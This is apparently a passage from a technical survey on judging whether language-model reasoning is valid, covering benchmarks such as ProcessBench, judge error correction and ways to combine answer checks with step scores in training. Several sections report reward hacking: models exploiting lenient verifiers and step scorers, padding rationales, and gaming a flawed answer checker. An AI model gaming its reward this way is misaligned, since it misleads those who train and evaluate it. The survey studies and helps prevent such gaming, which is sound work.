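The labels in this study came from matching final answers, and the judge received the model's solution without the reasoning trace behind it. A solution that reached 48 by rationale B's route would be labeled correct. The training also left out questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, where a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge would be most likely to fail. The results show that a model can learn to predict which of its answers are right. Testing whether it can also learn to tell rationale A from rationale B would require validity labels like the ones Kawabata and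 Sugawara got from GPT-4.

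## Measuring how reliable a scorer is

With validity labels, a developer can test whether a scorer distinguishes valid rationales from invalid ones that reach the right answer, but only if the test set contains enough of the invalid ones. Suppose it contains 50 valid rationales with right answers, 10 invalid rationales with right answers (false positives) and 40 rationales with wrong answers. A program that checks only the final answer accepts the 60 with right answers and rejects the 40 with wrong ones. It scores 90% accuracy but accepts all 10 false positives. A judge that ignores the steps, solves the problem itself and compares answers can get the same 90%.

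Accuracy on a mixed set therefore mostly measures the ability to spot wrong answers. Yang and colleagues distinguish this ability from detecting faulty steps, and call for a step-level measure in addition to outcome accuracy.

### Building a test set

1. Collect rationales from the models and tasks that the scorer will face.
2. Include invalid rationales with right answers on purpose. Good places to look are questions the model rarely gets right and solutions that a preliminary judge flags. Record how many solutions come from each source, because the sample no longer resembles the model's ordinary output.
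3. Have several experts label each rationale without seeing the scorer's verdict or one another's labels. Give them written rules for missing steps, harmless errors and errors that the model later corrects.
4. Report how often the experts agree. Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution in their study of shortcuts, so nobody knows how close their judge's 75% agreement is to the agreement between two experts.
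5. Report the results separately for right and wrong answers. Among right answers, give the share of valid rationales the scorer accepts and the share of invalid ones it rejects. Almost every rationale with a wrong answer is invalid, so there the useful measure is how often the scorer finds the first wrong step.

If a language model has to stand in for the experts, it should come from a different family than the judge that supplied the training reward. Yang and colleagues call the test circular when both models come from the same family.

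### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows much of this procedure for mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. A scorer has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. In one solution, the model correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208°, then writes that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). The sign is wrong, so the correct label is that step.

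Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same label. Their agreement was much lower on invalid solutions, where they had to choose the same step:

| Dataset | Invalid among right-answer solutions | First three experts agreed, valid solutions | First three experts agreed, invalid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
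| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 80.1% | 47.8% |

These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, mostly because no three experts agreed. The benchmark therefore tests scorers on the clearer cases. The experts saw reference solutions, because they had hesitated to label difficult problems without them.

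The 51.8% figure comes from 2024 models on Olympiad-level problems, and newer models may do better. The table still helps a developer estimate how many solutions to collect. If a scorer catches 60 of 100 false positives, its true detection rate is roughly 50% to 70%. Finding 100 false positives by random sampling would take about 190 solutions with right answers at Omni-MATH's rate and about 2,900 at GSM8K's.

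The main ProcessBench score is an F1 that differs from the one used earlier. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on invalid solutions, where the scorer must name the right step, and accuracy on valid ones. Even this score can hide a complete failure on false positives. A scorer that found the first error in every wrong-answer solution and accepted every right-answer solution would miss all 521 false positives in the benchmark. Its average F1 would still be 88.8, higher than the best score in the original study, 87.9 by OpenAI's o1-mini. The data include whether each final answer is correct, so a developer can calculate the results for right-answer solutions separately.

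### Current scores and labelling rules

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested newer models on ProcessBench and on two collections of harder proofs, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. The scores for the harder collections are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, so guessing gives 50:

| Scorer | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
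|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

PRM800K is a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short mathematical solutions. The small model trained on it nearly matches the commercial models on ProcessBench, but does only a little better than guessing on IMO-GradingBench. It accepted about 79% of the proofs there, while human graders passed about 30%. A scorer's ProcessBench result is therefore a poor basis for choosing it to score proofs.

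None of the commercial models reached o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. The prompts differed, but much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the labels, since these models are unlikely to be worse than o1-mini at checking short solutions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while the LeanPRM labels mark the first step that lacks one. A scorer trained on the LeanPRM labels would then flag some true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench accepts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest this explanation for their model's lower score, but have not tested it directly. At three points in a longer training run, they counted 158, 236 and 379 flags that came before the ProcessBench label. The training data also changed during that run, so the change in labelling rules may not be the only cause.

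LeanPRM labels proof steps with a program instead of experts, which can mislabel sound steps as wrong. A Claude model writes each step of a proof in English and in Lean, and the first Lean step that fails marks the matching English step as wrong. A second model is meant to filter out failures that concern only the formal language. A judge then read 60 steps assigned to the two most common classes of mathematical error and found 26 of them sound.

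On the project's own 200-proof benchmark, the labels from all four commercial models differed from the official ones on the same 26 proofs. Some of these differences could be due to errors in the official labels, while others depend on labeling conventions. For example, one proof contains 19 steps that look correct but stops before reaching its conclusion, and the benchmark labels its last step as wrong.

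### Judging advanced proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error is often a slip in notation and a later one may ruin the argument. They marked errors as fatal or recoverable.

A judge had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. "Balanced F1" is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid and invalid proofs:

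| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, explanation checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
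| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation, and a test that reads only verdicts gives full credit for them.

Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied, so the absolute scores would probably be higher on ordinary proofs.

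Gemini and GPT-5.2 have almost the same verdict-only F1 but make opposite errors. Gemini accepts half of the invalid proofs, while GPT-5.2 rejects a third of the valid ones. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission as a real gap.

Whether a judge is too generous or too strict may matter especially in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against verifiers whose errors the researchers could measure exactly. The model exploited verifiers that were too generous, whereas overly strict ones only weakened the training signal. The researchers could predict these results by measuring beforehand which outputs each verifier wrongly preferred, but not from the verifier's overall accuracy. The experiments covered only artificial access-control rules, so the same measurement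 may not predict results in mathematics.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge and accepted a proof only if eight separate readings all approved it. On 94 new proofs, this raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0%, while acceptance of valid ones fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight readings had been independent, each with an 81.4% chance of approving a valid proof, all eight would have approved only 19% of the valid proofs. A judge's repeated verdicts on one proof are therefore far from independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

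### Skill on one criterion may not transfer to another

A scorer that does well on validity can still be poor at groundedness or utility. Lee and Hockenmaier based the conclusions reported earlier on three sets of published results. In the set covering commonsense questions, a small model trained to recognise whether one text supports another judged groundedness accurately but was more than ten points behind prompted language models on validity. Many older scorers use such a model to judge both.

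The survey compares validity, measured by scores on ProcessBench, with utility, measured by success at picking solutions with correct answers. Across the scorers, one accounted for 69% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.69). Some of this link may reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at both. Training on examples that did well on both criteria produced a strong scorer.

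The 2024 ProcessBench results show that utility-trained scorers are weak at finding invalid steps. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on how often each step led to the right answer, had an average F1 of 31.5, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. The two also had different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Zheng and colleagues point out that utility labels become less trustworthy on hard problems, where many continuations reach the right answer through invalid steps.

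### Comparing scorers among right answers

Schumann and Riezler compared several scorers on the task that an answer check cannot do at all. Llama 3 models wrote 32 rationales for each multiple-choice question. The researchers took questions for which the most common answer was right, kept the rationales that led to it, and had each scorer pick one. They used 200 questions per dataset. The table gives the share of picks that were valid:

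| How the rationale was chosen | 1B model, AQuA | 8B model, AQuA | 8B model, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.0% | 81.5% | 63.3% |
| Longest | 26.0% | 53.0% | 36.0% |
| Shortest | 47.0% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Truncation score | 37.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Answer confidence | 57.5% | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Trained outcome model | 67.3% | 90.3% | 81.0% |
| Outcome model with solvability | 70.0% | 92.0% | 83.5% |
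| Best possible | 79.5% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Matching the known answer or counting votes would do no better here than choosing at random. The best possible result is below 100% because some questions have no valid candidate.

The truncation score ranks rationales higher when the answer stays improbable until late. It did worse than chance in all three columns, probably because a valid derivation makes the answer steadily easier to predict, while a rationale that digresses and then abruptly states the answer keeps it improbable until the end. Answer confidence, the probability of the chosen option after the full rationale, did better than chance. But for the 8B model, choosing the shortest rationale did better still on both datasets, so any test of a new scorer should include length as a baseline.

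The outcome model closed 62% of the gap between random choice and the best possible result for the 1B model on AQuA. It learned from the Llama model's internal representations of about three million rationales, labeled only by whether their final answers were right. Valid reasoning leads to right answers more often than invalid reasoning does, so a scorer trained to predict right answers can learn some signs of validity. Weighting the right-answer examples by the estimated solvability of their questions added another 1.7 to 2.7 points in these three columns.

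A language model that could see the known answer supplied the validity labels. Schumann and Riezler checked it against human judgments, but its errors still affect every row. The comparison also cannot show how prompted judges rank against the other scorers, because the labels themselves came from a prompted judge.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

When a judge estimates how common invalid rationales are, its errors can push the estimate up or down. Sensitivity is the share of invalid rationales that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of valid ones that it passes. The judge's flags consist of real cases that it catches and valid rationales that it wrongly flags:

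observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 24% of a model's rationales. The corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 20%. The denominator is 0 for a judge that flags at random, and the closer it is to 0, the more the correction magnifies sampling error.

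The same formula applies to shortcuts. On the experts' sample, the panel of models that Ren and colleagues used had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 83%. With these figures, the formula gives:

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 2.2% | −33% |

The second row is the break-even point mentioned earlier, below which the panel's rates could be too high instead of too low. The last row is impossible because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Its error rates evidently differ between easy and hard problems.

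The extra flagged solutions in the experts' sample also distort the error rates. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 solutions, and experts label 50 of the flagged solutions and 50 of the unflagged ones. They find 30 shortcuts among the flagged solutions and 5 among the unflagged. In this sample, sensitivity is 30/35, or 86%, and specificity is 45/65, or 69%.

But each flagged solution in the sample stands for 2 in the full set, and each unflagged one stands for 18. The full set therefore contains about 60 shortcuts that the judge caught and 90 that it missed, along with 40 clean solutions that it flagged and 810 that it passed. The correct sensitivity is therefore 40% and the specificity 95%. Adjusting the observed 10% with these figures gives the correct 15%, while the unweighted figures give −38%. The panel's 61% and 17% are probably both too high for the same reason, though by less, since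 only 107 of the 300 solutions in the experts' sample had been flagged earlier.

Ren and colleagues avoided this problem when they corrected the earlier judge's results. They used the share of its flags that experts confirmed and the share of its passed solutions in which experts found a shortcut. Sampling extra flagged solutions does not distort either share. In physics, the judge flagged about 13% of solutions. Experts confirmed 54% of the flags and found shortcuts in 17% of the solutions it had passed:

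0.54 × 0.13 + 0.17 × 0.87 = 0.22

About two thirds of the corrected rate comes from solutions the judge had passed. The published percentages imply that this part is estimated from 12 shortcuts among 72 labelled solutions, so it is imprecise.

The same correction may also not suit every group. The later panel caught 76% of the experts' shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. The judge's errors can distort comparisons between models or scorers. If its error rates are equal for both sides, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If it is more lenient towards one side, the measured scores can differ even when there is no true difference.

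### A strict critic in geometry

A judge can assess most rationales correctly and still help little in choosing an answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 441 hard problems. A single solution had the right answer 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 did for 68.9% of problems.

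For 195 problems with at least one right answer, the researchers selected one rationale that reached it and one that reached a competing wrong answer. GPT-5.4 read each rationale separately, without knowing which answers were right, and decided whether the given facts supported the derivation:

| Verdict | Right-answer rationales | Wrong-answer rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 0 |
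| Refuted | 181 | 195 |

The critic accepted only 6% of the right-answer rationales. When its score included its confidence, it rated the right-answer rationale higher in 16 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 177. With ties broken at random, the critic picks the right answer 53.6% of the time.

The critic's verdict matches the answer's correctness for only 207 of the 390 rationales, so it looks almost useless for predicting whether an answer is correct. It could still be excellent at identifying valid reasoning, because a small model may well reach most of its right answers on hard geometry problems through invalid steps. The common errors the critic reported include invented relations and theorems applied to problems that do not meet their conditions.

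The evidence for the critic's accuracy is limited. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked on right-answer rationales, but only 8 of those were refutations. Eight correct refutations are compatible with an error rate of about 30% among refutations. A second model agreed with 33 of 34 verdicts, but it may make the same mistakes as the critic. Yue and Qu note that about 12% of the refutations concern facts about the diagram that the text did not fully specify. If all of those were mistaken, and equally common among right and wrong answers, the share of right-answer rationales that are supported would rise from 6% to about 17%.

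## Combining scores for selection and training

A scorer that is poor at choosing answers, like the geometry critic, can still be useful alongside an answer check because the two make different mistakes. In the ticket problem, the answer check accepts rationale B, which a validity judge should reject. The judge may miss that 24 + 24 is not 46 in rationale C, but the answer check rejects C. If a program keeps only solutions that pass both, rationale A remains.

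Suppose a model reasons validly on 20% of attempts and still reaches the right answer on 20% of the others. A judge accepts 80% of valid rationales and 30% of invalid ones. The valid share of the accepted solutions is then:

| Accepted by | Valid share |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% |
| Answer check alone | 56% |
| Both | 77% |

Together, the two scorers also reject a fifth of the valid solutions. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge solves the problem itself and favors solutions that match its answer, it might accept 60% of false positives, and only 63% of the accepted solutions would be valid.

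### Crediting the sound steps in C

An answer check gives C no credit for its two correct multiplications. This is a serious problem on hard questions, because a group of solutions that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's sampled answers were wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems.

Their method uses the answer check alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and switches to step scores only when every answer is wrong. A step's value is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The program subtracts the group's average value and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains only C, with step scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, and D, with 0.05, the results are:

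| Step | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| C, first multiplication | 2.03 | +1.51 |
| C, second multiplication | 1.04 | +0.30 |
| C, faulty addition | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D, only step | 0.05 | −0.90 |

Training therefore reinforces C's sound steps and discourages the error. One weakness is that the values grow with the number of steps, so a model could get more credit by padding its rationale with true statements.

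Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 24.8% with GRPO, 26.6% with a variant of GRPO without step scores, and 27.8% with this method. Using step scores on every question lowered this method's average to 21.7%. Replacing the answer check with the product of the step scores lowered it to 10.0%. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on that product received an average score of 0.51 from the step scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a different one, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the first scorer.

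### Filtering out solutions on which the scores disagree

A developer can also use process scores only to choose which solutions to train on. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) call their version PROF in *Beyond Correctness*. They show how a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, using a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the other two. Those sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the model's deductions do not follow, but it still gives the right minimum number of weighings, 2.

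PROF works as follows:

1. The model writes more solutions than the training step needs, and a trained scorer rates every step.
2. The program separates right answers from wrong ones and keeps numbers as close to equal as possible.
3. Among right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, after marking down rationales with one step or very many.
4. Among wrong answers, one version keeps those with the lowest step scores and the other keeps a random selection.
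5. The model trains on the remaining solutions with an ordinary outcome reward.

If the program can keep only two of the four ticket solutions, it should keep A over B. The first version would also keep D over C, so it would neither penalize C's correct steps for a wrong answer nor reward them.

Claude judged 26.3% of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that reached the right answer to be flawed. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would be expected to remove 50%. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions are flawed, and the filter discards about 44% of all the sound solutions.

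Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | Outcome reward | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, right answers filtered by score | PROF, both groups filtered by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering right answers by score helped all three models, but filtering wrong answers as well hurt the Llama model. The evidence that PROF improves rationales is weaker. Among test solutions with right answers, Claude found flaws in 6% after PROF and 8% after training on the outcome reward alone. Each PROF training step uses more compute because of the extra sampling, but Ye and colleagues report that PROF still did better when both methods had the same compute.

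### Discounting questions near the guessing rate

PROF compares solutions to the same question. Schumann and Riezler instead give less weight to whole questions on which the model may be guessing. They multiply each solution's advantage by the probability that the model can solve the question. For a five-option question with 32 samples, a right answer receives:

| Right answers | Reward minus group average | Probability of being solvable | Adjusted advantage |
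|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 28 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Without the adjustment, right answers to rarely solved questions have the most influence, although they are the most likely to be right by luck. Schumann and Riezler also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 2,000 right-answer rationales, grouped by how often the model solved the question. Rationales for questions of intermediate difficulty improved it most. Their modified outcome model, whose results appear in the previous section, applies the same idea by using the question's solvability, instead of 1, as the training target for a right answer.

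They trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA with and without the adjustment. The adjustment raised process accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% on AQuA, from 46.3% to 50.0% on MATH and from 71.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K. Answer accuracy rose by less than one point. On MATH, ordinary training had raised answer accuracy from 45.1% to 62.5% but left process accuracy at about 46%, so the adjustment improved process accuracy where the outcome reward had not. The model's answers also became less varied, and fewer questions had at least one right answer among four samples.

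The weight is the same for every solution to a question, so it cannot distinguish A from B. It also depends on a realistic guessing rate. On AIME, where guessing succeeds once in a thousand times, the formula gives a question with no right answers in 32 samples a 97% probability of being solvable. It would therefore discount almost nothing, although false positives can be common there.

### Keeping rubric items that correlate with right answers

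Rubrics can examine the rationale directly, but someone has to write them. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, have the model write items for its own rationales and update them throughout training, whereas the Rubric Reward Model used fixed rubrics. A separate model decides which sampled rationales satisfy each item. The program keeps an item if it meets two conditions:

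- Some rationales satisfy it and others do not.
- Its correlation with having the right answer exceeds 0.2.

The reward is 1 or −1 for the answer plus a rubric score between 0 and 1. The model is also rewarded for the share of its rubric items that the program keeps, which discourages items that every rationale satisfies.

This selection rule can bring back the flaw of answer checking. Here are two possible items for the ticket problem:

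| Item | A | B | C | D | Correlation with right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges each child half the adult fare | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0 | Dropped |
| Works out a cost for the four children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.58 | Kept |

The program drops the item that identifies B's error and keeps one that B satisfies. This happens more often on questions with many false positives, where invalid reasoning reaches the right answer. If 20% of a model's attempts are valid and 20% of the others reach the right answer, an item that detected validity perfectly would have a correlation of 0.67 with answer correctness. On a yes/no question where only 2% of attempts are valid and half of the others are right, the same item would have a correlation of 0.14, and the program would drop it.

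Adding the rubric score to the outcome reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.3% for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 42.1% to 42.9% for a four-billion-parameter one. Rewarding only the rubric score also improved accuracy, but rewarding random scores did not. Even the rubric-only version depends on known answers, because the program uses them to choose the rubric items. Sheng and colleagues did not measure whether the rationales became more valid. A developer could check whether the chosen items detect invalid reasoning by testing them on solutions that reach the right answer and that experts have labeled for validity.

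### Combining signals without a known answer

Shukla and colleagues propose a score for detecting silent failures, their term for false positives, when no known answer is available. It has four components:

- Credibility: how likely the steps are to be valid, according to a verifier.
- Support: how strongly the rationale implies the answer, and how often changing an important step changes the answer in the predicted direction.
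- Consensus: how far the model's other sampled answers agree.
- Stability: how similar the rationales for the most common answer are.

The combined score is a weighted geometric mean of the four scores. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It writes 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct answer, $15. High consensus with low credibility or support may indicate a silent failure like this one.

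The score gives no verdict if fewer than two of the altered steps pass its quality checks. Shukla and colleagues assume that each alteration has a 55% chance of passing. Trying three alterations would then leave 42.5% of solutions without a verdict, and trying five would leave 13.1%. They estimate that the full procedure uses 12 to 25 times as many tokens as writing the solution.

The score as a whole is untested, and it treats every component as necessary, which is doubtful. A valid rationale for an easy question may have little effect on the answer, and A and E would lower the stability score because they reach 48 in different ways. A low score is therefore a reason to check the rationale more closely, but it doesn't show that the rationale is invalid.

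*CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related combination in training. Its reward uses known answers, but a judge rates how well the rationale supports the chosen option without seeing which option is correct. The reward falls when the model's confidence exceeds that support, for example if the model correctly picks "swallow" with near-total confidence but claims that bats lay eggs. On mathematics questions, Gemma 2 9B's rationales received a support rating of 90.0% from a judge not used in training, compared with 83.9% after outcome-only training. Its accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 61.8%. Other results were mixed, and on medical questions Ministral 3 8B was 2.2 points less accurate than with the outcome reward. Each model trained on only 200 questions, and no humans checked the support ratings.

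### Adding scores or requiring all to pass

Suppose a reward weights the average step score at 0.8 and the answer check at 0.2. A model pads C with 17 true remarks such as "There are six people in the party", each scoring 0.99. C's average step score rises from 0.68 to 0.94, and its reward is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.75. E is valid and reaches 48, but suppose the step scorer rates its unusual route at only 0.60. E then earns 0.68, less than C, whose answer is wrong. Multiplying the two scores instead gives C a reward of 0 and E a reward of 0.60.

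A smaller process weight prevents this reversal but not every kind of exploitation. When Ye and colleagues added step scores to the reward, right answers still scored higher than wrong ones, but the model learned to write long, repetitive rationales. This is probably because only the process score varies when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, and GRPO magnifies the differences. Multiplying the process and answer scores instead of adding them removes the incentive to write such rationales when all the answers are wrong, but not when all are right.

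In the one direct comparison, *SAIL-RL* (2025) found that multiplying rewards instead of adding them raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points on three image-reasoning benchmarks. *StructReward* (2026) makes only the process reward depend on whether the answer is right. Under its formula, a well-formatted solution gets 0.10 if the answer is wrong, 0.35 if the answer is right but no steps match the reference, and up to 1.21 if the steps match too. A would get much more than B, but C would get nothing for its sound steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) proposes a softer rule that gives good reasoning a small reward even when the answer is wrong.

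A second score can also limit the damage from a faulty answer checker. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) multiplied the checker's result by another model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the solution. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, training on this combined score raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the checker alone taught the model to exploit the flaw.

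Adding scores can work when the process score is reliable or its influence is temporary. Palandye and colleagues rewarded a small model for matching the intermediate results in reference solutions. This reward alone gave the highest accuracy, 63.7%, but only 22% of 45 rationales were well formed. Giving the answer a 10% weight produced 61.1% accuracy and 60% well-formed rationales. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, found that with a fixed process weight, the process reward eventually rose while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many process rewards, including weighted sums, without finding one that helped.

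With more than two scores, the choice of average also matters. Suppose three of the four components proposed by Shukla and colleagues are 0.9 and credibility is low:

| Rule | Credibility 0 | Credibility 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but a credibility score of 0.1 still leaves a middling total if the other scores are high. Taking the minimum is stricter, but one badly calibrated component can decide the result. Stricter rules also reject more valid rationales. If four independent checks each accept 90% of valid rationales, only 66% pass all four.

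### When step checking repays its compute

A system can decline to answer when a rationale fails its checks. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with open-weight models. One model rewrites a solution as steps with stated justifications, judge models check them, and the system then certifies the answer or declines.

The benefit depends on how accurate the answers already are. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. Then:

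right ÷ wrong among certified answers = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)

On GPQA science questions, the strongest configuration started with 56.3% of answers right. It certified 35.0% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. This implies that right answers passed about 5.5 times as often as wrong ones, though the ratio is approximate because the system could try up to three answers. For 95% of certified answers to be right, the ratio would have to be about 15, or 171 if only 10% of answers were right at the start.

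The next table converts the results for the same configuration to counts per 100 attempts:

| Questions | Right and wrong without checking | Right and wrong after certification | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56 and 44 | 31 and 4 | 0.65 |
| AIME 2025 | 49 and 51 | 20 and 1 | 0.58 |
| MATH-500 (first 100) | 97 and 3 | 85 and 1 | 5.7 |

Ignoring compute, declining to answer is worthwhile on GPQA if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 0.65 times the benefit of a right one. On the MATH problems, where most answers were already right, the harm would have to be more than 5.7 times the benefit.

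But voting can also be set up to leave questions unanswered. The certification system wrote about 45,000 tokens per GPQA question, enough for eight ordinary solutions. Accepting an answer only when all eight solutions agreed covered the same 35% of questions, and 82.9% of the accepted answers were right. The certification system's lead of 4.8 points has an uncertainty interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the lead may not be real.

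The extra compute could still be worthwhile if users need a checked rationale as well as an answer. The evidence is discouraging, because an outside model rejected the rationales for 25 of the 92 certified right answers. That model judged abridged versions and may have made mistakes, but a certificate from this system clearly doesn't prove that a rationale is valid.

Many declines were also unrelated to the reasoning. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the rewriting model produced an invalid structure. On AIME, 69 of 90 attempts ended in execution errors. Developers should count these failures separately, since fixing them could raise coverage without making the judges more lenient.

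### Combinations by purpose

These combinations require known answers, except when the purpose is to pick one sample. If training uses a majority vote in place of the known answer, the developer must also watch for the model collapsing to one repeated answer. Rewards for answers that depend on the reasoning also need a check that the answer is correct, since an answer can depend on a false step.

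| Purpose | Workable combination | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation | Report accuracy and, separately, the share of right answers with valid rationales, corrected for the judge's errors | The judge is stricter with some models than others, which can change rankings like those of Ren and colleagues |
| Picking one sample | Vote on the answer, use a validity scorer to choose among its rationales, and decline if agreement or validity is low | All samples share an error, the scorer favours a particular length, or technical failures look like cautious declines |
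| Filtering training data | Keep right answers, drop those with the lowest process scores, and discount multiple-choice questions near the guessing rate | The filter removes unusual valid solutions such as E and leaves many false positives |
| Reinforcement learning | Let the answer check decide between right and wrong, use process scores to rank right answers, and use step scores when every answer is wrong | The process score rises while accuracy or an independent judge's score does not |
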